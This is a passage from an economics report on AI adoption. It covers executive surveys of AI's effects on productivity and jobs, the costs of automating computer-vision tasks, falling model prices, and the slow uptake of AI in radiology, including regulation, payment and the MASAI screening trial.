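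The economists could check this figure because they also asked how much AI had changed the firm's revenue and employment. Revenue growth minus employment growth gives the change in revenue per worker. If an executive reports that AI made staff 3% more productive, but that it raised revenue by 1% and left the number of staff unchanged, the implied gain is only 1%. Calculated this way, the average gain in 2025 was 0.6%, a third of what executives had claimed directly. For 2026, executives directly predicted a gain of 3.0%, while their answers on revenue and employment implied 1.8%.

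Baslandze and colleagues attribute the difference to delay and to quality improvements that have not yet shown up in sales. They point out that, in each of four broad sectors, the productivity gain executives reported for 2025 is about as large as the gain implied by their revenue forecasts for 2026, so revenue may rise a year after productivity does. But the 2026 figures were still forecasts, made by the same people who had reported the gains. The 2025 figures would look the same if executives overrated a tool they had just paid for, or if staff spent the saved time on work that brings in no revenue. Actual revenue for 2026 will help decide between these explanations.

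The calculation also helps explain why the two surveys differ. When asked directly, at least a quarter of the financial executives reported a productivity gain of 1% or more in a single year, which is hard to reconcile with 89% of firms noticing no effect in three years. By the calculation from revenue, at least three quarters of firms had no gain. That is much closer to the result of Yotzov and colleagues, who also define productivity by sales. An executive can believe both that staff get more done and that sales per employee have not changed.

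Both surveys find small effects on jobs. After weighting, the financial executives' answers imply that AI will reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Large firms expect to cut 0.7% of their staff, while smaller ones expect to grow modestly. The executives expect a bigger change in the mix of jobs, with routine clerical workers' share of employment falling by more than two percentage points in three years. They rated lower labour costs among their weaker motives for investing, at 2.0 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.9 for more efficient production.

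These two papers agree but are not fully independent, since they share an author, Brent Meyer, and both drew on the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. The Census Bureau, whose evidence is separate, has twice asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the winter of 2023–24, Tabarrok reports, 2.8% said AI had increased it, 2.6% said AI had decreased it and 94.6% reported no change. Two years later the shares were 2.3%, 2.0% and 95.7%, with similar answers from firms of every size. These are presumably shares of the businesses that use AI. Only about 5% of all businesses used it in the first of those winters, so if the shares referred to all businesses, practically every user would have had to report a change.

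An answer of "no change" may hide some effects of AI. A firm that decides not to replace a retiring bookkeeper can truthfully say that AI has not reduced its workforce, particularly if it hired someone else that year. In the PYMNTS survey, 26% of respondents said that because of AI they had skipped a full-time hire, ended a contract, cut hours or laid someone off. Skipped hires were about four times as common as layoffs. PYMNTS's sample makes the 26% figure doubtful, but the pattern matches what executives told Yotzov and colleagues about the next three years. If firms mostly adjust by hiring less, the people affected are job seekers, whom surveys of employers and their current staff don't reach.

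### The reasons firms give for holding back

More than 40% of the firms surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues did not invest in AI in 2025. The economists asked these roughly 300 firms why, and each could give several reasons. The last column of the table assigns each reason to a step between a working system and a changed workplace.

| Reason for not investing | Share of non-investing firms | What it concerns |
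|---|---|---|
| The technology is immature | 42% | Capability |
| Staff lack training | 36% | Organisational barrier |
| Privacy | 36% | Legal and organisational risk |
| Uncertain capabilities | 33% | Capability |
| Not applicable in the industry | 21% | Relevance |
| Too expensive | 18% | Deployment cost |
| Bias | 14% | Legal and organisational risk |
| No data | 11% | Organisational barrier |
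| Unimpressed by AI | 7% | Capability |
| Restrictions | 4% | Permission |

The most common reason concerns the technology itself, so slow organisations are not the only explanation. Firms and AI researchers are discussing similar but not identical things here, since a task can be feasible in the researchers' sense while nobody offers a product that a finance director would trust with the firm's invoices. A finance director who calls AI immature may have last tried a chatbot in 2023, and the survey doesn't show whether such doubts are well-founded or outdated.

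Cost ranks surprisingly low, at 18%, probably because of the kind of AI that most firms have in mind. More than half of the smaller firms in the survey planned to spend $20,000 or less on AI in 2026, mostly on subscriptions, services and training. Few firms reject a chatbot subscription because of its price. The large costs come when a firm wants a system that fits its own data and procedures, and firms that have not reached that stage have not yet faced them. An office chatbot also doesn't usually need a regulator's permission, so regulation would have little effect on the average firm even if it completely prevented adoption in a few industries.

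Irrelevance would probably rank higher in a sample more representative of the whole economy. The most common industries in the CFO Survey are finance, manufacturing, professional services and information technology, and all but manufacturing consist mainly of office work. In the Census data, AI use is highest in information, professional services, education and finance, and lower in construction, transport and other industries that involve physical work, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Health care shows the same contrast, with nursing and residential care facilities using AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services, Kent Applied reports. A roofing company may reasonably see no use for a text generator without making any forecast about robots.

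Workers at small businesses name similar obstacles. In a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos, 47% mentioned privacy or security, 41% found it unclear how AI applied to their business and 41% cited a lack of skills. Only about one in ten had been offered formal training, according to MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*. The foundation belongs to a business lobby and runs an AI training programme for small firms, so it has some interest in finding that these firms lack training. But the financial executives, who had no such programme to promote, also put untrained staff near the top of their list.

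The Ipsos survey also indicates how far firms that have AI are from relying on it. Among workers who use AI, 64% use it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting and summarising, and 26% use it for recurring tasks. Only 6% use it to automate a workflow with little human involvement, which is the use closest to what AI researchers forecast when they give a date for "unaided machines".

Many of the obstacles that firms name do not stop them for long from spending at least a little on AI. The share of financial executives whose firms invest in AI was due to rise from 59% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. If no earlier investors dropped out, nearly two thirds of the firms that had not invested planned to start within a year of calling the technology immature or their staff untrained. These figures somewhat overstate the rise, because the economists counted any planned spending above zero for 2026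 but used a yes-or-no question for 2025. The median firm planned to spend only $35,000, or about $300 per employee for a workforce of 118.

### What managers cannot see or were not asked

Some employees use AI without the knowledge of the person who answers the survey for their firm. If firms knew about all their employees' AI use, the share of workers who use AI could not exceed the share whose firm reports using it. Yet Allen reports that 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, while the businesses that reported any AI use that winter employed only 32% of workers. Taken at face value, these figures mean that at least a fifth of the workers who use AI have an employer that did not report it. The two surveys cover slightly different groups (government employees do not work for a business, for example), so the true share could be smaller or larger. The Ipsos survey also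 suggests that employers miss some AI use, since 19% of workers said adoption at their organisation came mostly from employees trying out tools on their own, and only 11% said it came mostly from the organisation's guidance.

Executives who hear little about this kind of use will tend to underestimate adoption, but it is less clear whether they also underestimate its effects. If an employee uses a chatbot to finish a report an hour early and doesn't tell anyone, the firm gains nothing that would appear in its accounts.

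Yotzov and colleagues also didn't report what executives think AI will be able to do by 2028. An executive who predicts a productivity gain of 1.4% may expect slightly better chatbots that his firm will use fully, or much more capable AI that it will be slow to adopt. The forecast alone isn't enough to tell whether executives disagree with AI researchers about the technology.

Firms are good at predicting their own use of AI over short periods. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), around 9% of firms planned at the beginning of 2025 to use AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, makes the same comparison over a longer period. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share of users to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by only 14%. By the fourth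 quarter of 2025 their forecast was almost exact, with just over 20% expecting to use AI and just over 21% using it two quarters later. These figures are totals, so some firms may have dropped their plans while others adopted AI without having planned to.

A manager can forecast six months ahead largely by knowing what the firm has already decided to buy, but forecasting three years ahead is much harder. Baslandze and colleagues find that the CFO Survey's respondents predict their own sales, prices and wages well a year ahead, but firms have long experience with those quantities and almost none with the effects of AI. The executives' forecasts extend no more than three years, to around 2028, which is 14 years before the researchers' 50% date for HLMI. An executive who expects to lose 0.7% of his staff by 2028 could therefore accept the researchers' date without changing his answer.

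Surveys of existing firms also omit firms that don't exist yet. As Business Standard notes, the estimate of 1.75 million fewer jobs excludes jobs that new businesses will create, along with any that result from higher incomes, lower prices and new products. This omission may matter more for AI than for most technologies, because younger firms already use AI more than older ones, and a firm that starts with AI has no old workflow to rebuild. New firms could also make the job losses larger by taking customers from established competitors whose executives did not anticipate them.

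A business can lose revenue when its customers adopt AI, whether or not it uses AI itself. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses that frequently use AI estimated that they were losing 7% of their revenue because customers now used AI instead of paying them. A translation agency that closes because its clients have switched to a chatbot may never have used AI, and it no longer receives the questionnaire after it closes.

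## When automation costs more than the worker: the MIT study of computer vision

Cost ranked low among the reasons firms gave for not investing in AI, probably because most were thinking of a subscription rather than a system built for their own work. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated what such systems would cost employers across the United States. Three of the five authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and one at IBM, and the two institutions' joint laboratory funded the research. The researchers chose computer vision, software that interprets images, because its costs were easier to model than those of other kinds of AI.

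Until then, economists had mostly measured exposure, meaning whether AI might be able to do a task at all. Svanberg and colleagues also asked whether an employer would save money by using AI for the task. Often it would not, so a high exposure figure is not a forecast of automation. Some newer exposure measures include cost. For example, *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can do or reorganise a good part of it at sufficient quality, reliability and "effective cost". Two exposure figures may therefore not be comparable if only one includes cost.

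### Pricing 414 tasks

The tasks came from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which lists more than 19,000 tasks and links them to broader work activities. The team picked out 190 activities that computer vision might take over, such as inspecting items for damage, and reviewed the 1,922 matching combinations of task and activity by hand. They kept 420, of which 414 occur in businesses outside farming. The list includes interpreting an ultrasound image but not operating the scanner. It also leaves out driving, because a self-driving vehicle needs much more than vision.

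Next, the team asked people who knew each job for the highest error rate a qualified worker could have. On average, nine people answered for each task. The team found no respondents for 33 tasks, so they used the average required accuracy of the other tasks, 92%. Respondents also said whether anyone already recorded the images and outcomes that a system would learn from, and how expensive it would be to start.

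Accuracy matters so much because the last few percentage points are by far the most expensive. In the team's cost formula, halving the error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples. Around 40% of the tasks need accuracy above 95%, beyond the range of the data behind the formula, so their cost estimates are extrapolations.

The engineering estimate has an even narrower basis. For every task, the team assumed that a system would cost $1,765,000 to build and install over six months, plus $242,840 a year to maintain. Both figures come from a single earlier demand-forecasting project that did not involve images. More than four fifths of the upfront cost was for six IBM engineers at $40,000 a month each, and many firms would presumably look for something cheaper.

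The team compared these costs with the pay and benefits of the workers who do the task, multiplied by the task's share of their duties. They estimated that share from O*NET's ratings of each task's importance, not from hours worked. They assumed that a system lasts five years and discounted later costs and savings by 5% a year.

### What was worth automating

Vision tasks accounted for 1.6% of what American businesses outside farming paid their workers. At the prices of the time, firms would have saved money by automating tasks that made up 23% of that pay, or about 0.4% of all pay. Thirty-six percent of jobs included at least one exposed vision task, but only 8% included one worth automating.

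Most firms were too small to save money by automating vision tasks. The median employee worked at a firm with 500 to 749 people, where almost no vision task was worth automating. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work, so the 23% must come mostly from the largest companies.

The result changed only moderately when the researchers varied one assumption at a time. Cheaper engineering, cheaper data or a lower accuracy requirement raised the share to at most 33%. If a system's work were worth twice as much as a person's, the share would be 30%. In the most generous scenario, with free data, free computing and a small team costing $165,000 upfront and $122,840 a year, the share was still only 49%.

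Svanberg and colleagues also tested their measures of exposure and cost against American unemployment records from 2010 to 2020. Together, the measures explained 10.9% of the variation in unemployment risk, a good result for measures that cover only vision. But an older estimate that ignored costs explained 10.7%, so the test gives little reason to think that including costs improves predictions, although unemployment is an indirect sign of automation.

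### The break-even condition

The team uses a small bakery as an example. Checking ingredient quality makes up about 6% of a baker's duties. If five bakers earn $48,000 each, automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the cost of a system that can recognise spoiled food.

In general, automation pays if

*N* × *w* × *v* > *F*/*k* + *R* + *C* + *M*

The left side is the wages saved in a year. *N* is the number of workers who do the task, *w* is the yearly cost of each, and *v* is the share of their work that the system takes over. On the right, *F* is the upfront cost of development and integration, and dividing it by *k* turns it into a yearly amount. *R*, *C* and *M* are the yearly costs of running the system, checking its output and maintaining it. With a five-year life and a 5% discount rate, *k* is 1 + 1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³ + 1/1.05⁴, or about 4.55.

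The table applies this condition to the bakery and to an invented chain with 1,000 bakers. Svanberg and colleagues include no checking cost because they assume that a system as accurate as a worker takes over the task completely. The table assumes that checking takes up a fifth of the time saved, also an invented figure. The other costs follow the study, including 40 cents of computing for each hour of work replaced. Wages include benefits, which add about 45% and are left out of the study's bakery example. Neither column includes the cost of cameras or training images.

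| Yearly amount | Bakery with 5 bakers | Chain with 1,000 bakers |
|---|---|---|
| Wages and benefits saved | $20,900 | $4,173,100 |
| Development and integration | $388,300 | $388,300 |
| Running | $200 | $48,000 |
| Checking | $4,200 | $834,600 |
| Maintenance | $242,800 | $242,800 |
| Gain or loss | −$614,600 | +$2,659,400 |

Both employers would use the same system, and their bakers earn the same. The chain saves money only because it spreads $631,000 of fixed yearly costs over 200 times as many people. An employer would need about 190 bakers to break even. Whether a machine works "more cheaply" than people, as the definition of HLMI requires, can therefore depend on the size of the employer.

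A vendor can change the outcome for the small bakery. If the vendor builds the system once and sells it to 1,000 bakeries of this size, each bakery's share of the fixed costs falls to about $630 a year. After the costs of running and checking the system, nearly $16,000 of the yearly saving is left, which may well be enough to cover installation, support, and the vendor's sales costs and profit. But the owner saves this money only by cutting about a quarter of one job from a staff of five. Otherwise, the bakers have a little more time for other work.

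Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if one system did each vision task for the whole American economy, it would be worth automating tasks that account for 88% of the pay for vision work. Sharing systems within narrow industries would achieve most of this. The 88% is best read as an upper limit, since it includes the cost of developing and running the systems but not of recruiting and connecting thousands of customers. The team doubted that vendors would reach this scale soon, because a system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, and firms may refuse to share the images needed to train it.

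### Projections from 2022 prices

The team also projected the effect of cheaper systems. If costs fell by 50% a year from 2022, half of the vision work would be worth automating by 2026, though some would still not be worth it in 2042. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. Four years of 50% declines cut costs sixteenfold. At 20% a year, the same reduction would take a little over twelve years, so half of the work would be worth automating by the mid-2030s.

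Even in the 50% scenario, machines would take over only 6–8% of vision work a year at the peak. By comparison, about 11% of American private-sector jobs disappeared each year between 2017 and 2019, while new ones replaced them. Svanberg and colleagues therefore expected displacement to be substantial but gradual. In an article for Brookings, members of the team describe two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, which causes an initial disruption. They then automate the rest more slowly, as new business models emerge or costs fall much further.

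The percentages and dates are now mainly of historical interest because Svanberg and colleagues based their cost model on a 2014 image-recognition network that engineers had to train separately for each task. They knew about general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and acknowledged that automation would be more attractive if a model could do a task without extra training. But they thought such models were unlikely to replace specialised ones entirely, partly because they saw signs that progress was slowing.

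### Cheaper tokens, and the disputed price of a task

Language model providers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. The price of a million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, according to Stanford figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. But newer models often use many more tokens per task because they reason at length before they answer, so a task can cost more even as the price per token falls.

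Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracked the token price of reaching a given test score. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how the list prices of models on sale changed between January 2025 and July 2026, after adjusting for capability, and tried to do the same for completed tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied token prices by the number of tokens that models used to get the cost of running a whole test. A 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, described in Portuguese in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, also included token use.

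| Source | What is priced | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens, for a given test score | 9 to 900 times cheaper |
| Zhu | Tokens, for a given capability | About 40% cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A test, for a given score | 5 to 10 times cheaper |
| Emberson and Roodman | A test question, for a given score | 13 times cheaper |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A test, using the leading models of the day | 3 to 18 times more expensive |
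| Zhu | A completed task, for a given capability | Not established |

The two token estimates differ so much partly because Epoch AI tracked the price of reaching a particular score, while Zhu averaged over the whole market. Zhu's figure also depends on how one measures capability, and other reasonable methods give declines of 29% to 59% a year. Half of the decline came in two months, when cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu's main index did not fall between January and July 2026.

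The disagreement about tasks is smaller than it looks, because Zhu has withdrawn the result for the price per task that appeared in the first version of the paper. The data contain only one count of each model's token use, from the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all earlier months. They also cover only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman identified as the cheapest for their performance. Zhu therefore concludes that these data can neither confirm nor rule out the thirteenfold decline.

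Gundlach and colleagues and Emberson and Roodman both find a steep fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance. In an example from Emberson and Roodman, one of OpenAI's o3 models answered difficult science questions in 2025 at an average cost of $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for $0.0004 a question. But only a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the whole benefit. According to Pplware, the researchers themselves warn that real users don't do this and that a good test score is not the same as useful work. The fall also slows, from about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter after two years, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

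By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the leading models became several times more expensive each year, because those models were larger and reasoned for longer. AI therefore gets cheaper for an employer only if last year's performance is good enough for the job.

None of these studies compares the price with a wage, but a method from Redwood Research does. It estimates the longest task that a model can complete at least half the time for no more than a set fraction of the human cost, from 1/4 down to 1/32. Models fail more often at longer tasks, but when they succeed, they are more likely to stay within the cost limit on longer tasks than on shorter ones. For longer tasks, a model's reliability may therefore matter more than its price.

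### The costs that cheaper tokens leave in place

In the bakery example, free computing would hardly help, because running the system accounts for 3% of the chain's costs and far less than 1% of the small bakery's. Svanberg and colleagues pointed out that the parts of the cost that fall fastest soon stop mattering, and the slowest-falling part then limits how fast the total falls. The same applies to a language model that works for hours on each task, although its computing bill would be larger.

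Falling prices can even be a reason to wait. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why a customer should adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will arrive within months. A chatbot subscriber has little reason to wait, because switching costs almost nothing. A firm that has to spend heavily on integration has more reason to hesitate, especially if it would have to redo some of the work for the next model.

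The more important effect of general-purpose models is to lower the fixed cost. With the small engineering team from the study's most generous scenario, the bakery in the example would break even at about 48 bakers instead of about 190. If a ready-made model can recognise spoiled ingredients in a photo from the owner's phone, the bakery needs no engineers, and its size hardly matters. This is probably why many very small firms already use AI.

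To automate a whole workflow, someone usually has to connect a ready-made model to the firm's records and teach it the firm's rules. Svanberg and colleagues studied a manufacturer that wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and argued that no supplier of general-purpose models would have enough pictures of those parts. A current model might identify them using the firm's catalogue, but the firm would still have to supply the catalogue and keep it up to date.

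Checking costs, by contrast, grow with the amount of work, and a vendor cannot spread them over many customers. They make up more than half of the chain's costs in the table. If checking took more than about 84% of the time saved, the chain would lose money too, however cheap tokens were.

In a follow-up study, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) assume that firms can choose how much of each vision task to automate, while the earlier study allowed only full automation or none. Accuracy becomes so expensive near perfection that the cheapest choice is often to let AI do part of the task and pay people to do the rest. The researchers estimate that about 11% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating for an individual firm, mostly through partial automation. The share has not necessarily halved since 2024, because the two figures come from different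 models. Li and colleagues expect the same pattern for language models but measured it only for vision. A general-purpose model that is accurate enough from the start would spare firms much of the expense of improving accuracy.

The 2024 conclusion about scale still holds for systems that need customising. A large company can still find it worthwhile to automate a task that a small one should leave to its staff, and a shared product can still close that gap. The 23% figure and the dates no longer hold, because they depend on engineering costs that many firms no longer have to pay. The study also gives no reason to expect slow adoption where a ready-made model does the work reliably with little checking. If firms still don't use AI for such work, the reason must be something other than its price.

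## Radiology: approval, payment and the parts of the job that software does not cover

The United States has more radiologists, the doctors who specialise in reading medical scans, than it did in 2017, even though researchers released a free model that year that can check chest X-rays for pneumonia. The model, CheXNet, costs almost nothing to run, because it needs under a second per X-ray on a single consumer graphics card. In tests it was more accurate than a panel of radiologists, according to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

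### What Geoffrey Hinton predicted

At a machine-learning conference in Toronto in 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", but added that "it might be ten years", according to the podcast Data Skeptic. Deep learning is the method behind most modern image-recognition software. He was forecasting 2021, or possibly 2026, and gave no probability for either.

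The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice on training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on what software could learn to see in a scan, but the number of radiologists a country should train depends on much else. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Although he said this after the first date in his forecast had passed, the forecast can naturally be read that way. But the advice makes sense only if reading images is nearly the whole job.

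The advice would also have affected staffing beyond the period the forecast covered. A doctor who wrote about it for The New Republic was a third-year college student in 2016 and still in the second year of specialist training in 2024. If the advice had deterred students like this one, hospitals would have had fewer newly qualified radiologists in the late 2020s.

### More radiologists, and even more scans

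*A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez) quotes an economist who estimates that the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The American College of Radiology reports a rise of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. *Match Day 2026* (Radiology Business, 2026) reports that training programmes offered a record 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than the year before, but that fewer people applied. AI may have deterred some students, but they have many other reasons for choosing a specialty.

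The number of scans has grown faster than the number of radiologists. Caseloads have risen by about 31% since 2018, or almost 5% a year, according to Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden*. In a study of nearly four million emergency visits, doctors ordered 175 scans of the head, neck or spine per 1,000 visits in 2016 and 316 in 2025, AuntMinnie reports. The time radiologists take to report on a scan also rose by 177% between 2014 and 2024 in Medicare data, according to AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*.

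Britain has the same problem. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025* puts the shortage of consultant radiologists at 32%, or about 2,300 full-time posts. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year, while the workforce that reads them has grown by 3.9%. The college campaigns for more training places, so its estimate of how many radiologists the country needs is not neutral, but the difference in growth rates doesn't depend on that estimate. Hospitals in both countries have a strong motive to buy anything that saves radiologists' time.

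Digital imaging saved radiologists time without putting them out of work, so a profession's growth doesn't prove that its tools don't work. Mousa reports that when Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Hospitals laid off no radiologists as they made this change. Results came back sooner, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

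### From a validated model to routine use

A model that works in tests has to pass several more stages before a hospital uses it every day. DeepHealth (2026) makes a recent program that finds and describes suspicious areas in breast ultrasound images. The company tested it with 16 radiologists and reports that it cut their reading time by 37% and improved their sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, by 8%.

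Such results do not always carry over to the clinic. According to Mousa, 38% of the models whose developers reported the number of test sites in 2024 had been tested on data from only one hospital. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on images from elsewhere. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, cleared DeepHealth's program in July 2026 under a procedure called 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device performs as well as one already on the market. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. Assistive software, which leaves a doctor to read the scan and sign the report, usually goes through 510(k).

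Autonomous software, which works without a doctor, has to meet a much higher standard. Its developer must show that it will reject any scan it isn't fit to read. For example, the FDA allows IDx-DR to screen eye photographs for diabetic damage on its own, but only in adults not already diagnosed with it and only if the photographs are sharp enough.

In Europe, a manufacturer needs a CE mark instead of FDA clearance. For most diagnostic software, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to certify products) examines the evidence. One certificate then covers the whole European market.

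Neither authority's permission means that anyone has to pay for the product. DeepHealth's customers can bill under a Category III code, a temporary American billing code for new services, but the company says only that the scans "may be eligible" for payment.

Payment can spread a product quickly whether or not it helps patients. In 1998 the FDA approved an early form of computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms (breast X-rays). From 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid radiologists $7 more per screening mammogram if they used it, and by 2010 they used it for about 74% of mammograms. Mousa describes a study of 430,000 mammograms in which clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018.

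The hospital then has to choose a product, connect it to the image archive and test it on the hospital's own patients. Most programs look for one finding in one type of scan, so a hospital that wants broad coverage needs dozens. More than two thirds of the 740 companies on the FDA's list of AI devices have only one product listed, according to GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026). Some platforms run many programs together, but the radiologist still gets a list of separate answers instead of a description of the whole image.

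DeepHealth can skip much of the selling because its owner, RadNet, runs a chain of imaging centres. RadNet plans to have the program in use throughout the chain by the end of 2026, about five months after clearance. RadNet does some 700,000 breast ultrasounds a year, so its installation cost per scan should also be low.

Liability is another obstacle for autonomous software. Malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, so a hospital that let software sign reports would bear the risk itself. The maker of IDx-DR addresses this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if the clinics have followed the FDA's conditions.

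### Delay before and after clearance

By the end of 2025, the FDA's list contained 1,430 authorisations of AI devices, including 331 granted that year. Radiology accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430. Only about half of American radiologists use AI in any capacity, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, and that figure overstates AI's role because it includes people who use a single program now and then. About 60% of the models concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans.

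For assistive software, most of the delay seems to come after clearance. Hospitals have hundreds of cleared products to choose from and use few of them. Reviews can be fairly quick. Aidoc's CT triage software received a designation for priority treatment in September 2025 and apparently had clearance by the following June (Aidoc, 2026). But the regulator still has some influence on what is available. A retrained model generally needs a new authorisation, so products on sale lag behind the best current models.

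The delay for autonomous software is harder to divide among its causes. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurer for people on low incomes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Developers therefore have little reason to spend years collecting evidence for autonomous use. Payment and insurance rules thus partly explain why there are so few autonomous products, even though the FDA appears to be responsible.

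### What radiology departments say about AI

The British census is the best survey evidence because the head of every radiology department in the country answered it. Three quarters of departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The most common use, in 58% of departments, was to point out features of interest in a scan. Of the departments that used AI to help interpret images, nearly three quarters said it had no effect on their workload.

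Overall, one department in five said that AI had reduced its workload. In the previous census, 56% of department heads reported no significant change from AI and 37% reported more work, according to AuntMinnieEurope, so at most 7% could have reported less. If the questions are comparable, the benefits are spreading, though from a very low starting point. In a 2025 American survey, only 19% of respondents who had begun to pilot or use AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

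The same college also surveyed cancer centres, and 76% of those that use AI to outline tumours and organs on scans before radiotherapy said it saved work. Radiologists probably report less benefit because their task is different, not because they are playing down a rival. An oncologist who would otherwise draw the outlines by hand only has to correct them, whereas a radiologist still has to read the whole scan and also has to decide about any spot the software has marked.

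Report drafting is closer to the oncologists' case. Only 11% of radiology departments use AI for it, but 24% of those say it reduces their workload, the highest share for any use. The college says that funding is a significant barrier to adopting good tools, and that introducing and monitoring AI takes staff time, which these departments lack.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that AI can save radiologists work comes from a Swedish trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI). Researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women in the national screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one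 radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could use the software's findings as they read.

| Result | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for further tests (first 80,033 women) | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives (first 80,033 women) | 1.5% | 1.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 29% increase in detection, with a 95% confidence interval from 9% to 51%. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. *Augmentation or erosion?* is the source of the interim figures on recalls and false positives.

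Almost all of that saving came from dropping the second reader. About 90% of mammograms went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If two radiologists read the rest, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a 45% reduction. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the same software would save far less work.

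Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients, since some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women to count interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This reduction was not statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the trial to show that reading with AI was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, a statistically significant difference, and specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, so catching them early may well have helped. Much longer follow-up is needed to learn whether fewer women die.

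MASAI tested radiologists working with software. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing Hinton's forecast because it also measured AI on its own. The AI detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.04. On this one task, software was roughly as good as radiologists but not better.

### The case for and against reading without a doctor

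Some hospital executives want to go further. In 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network, makes the narrower claim that AI correctly reads 99.97% of essentially negative scans in low-risk patients, according to Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI*. Taken literally, this figure does not measure missed disease, because a program that labeled every scan normal would be right about all the negative ones.

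*Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company Vara obtained a European (CE) certificate, valid in 32 countries, for software that reports on normal breast screens with no direct review by a radiologist. The certificate permits such reports but doesn't mean that any screening programme has adopted them. It also seems to conflict with the view of Ángel Morales, a Spanish radiologist who says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that European law requires effective supervision by a radiologist. The two may be compatible if a radiologist can supervise the system without looking at every scan.

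In the United States, the movement so far is towards software that drafts reports. In June 2026, the FDA granted Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports its Breakthrough designation, which is meant to speed up access to important devices. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced the same designation for a competing product in November. The designation is not a clearance, and a clinician would still approve each report drafted by Aidoc's software.

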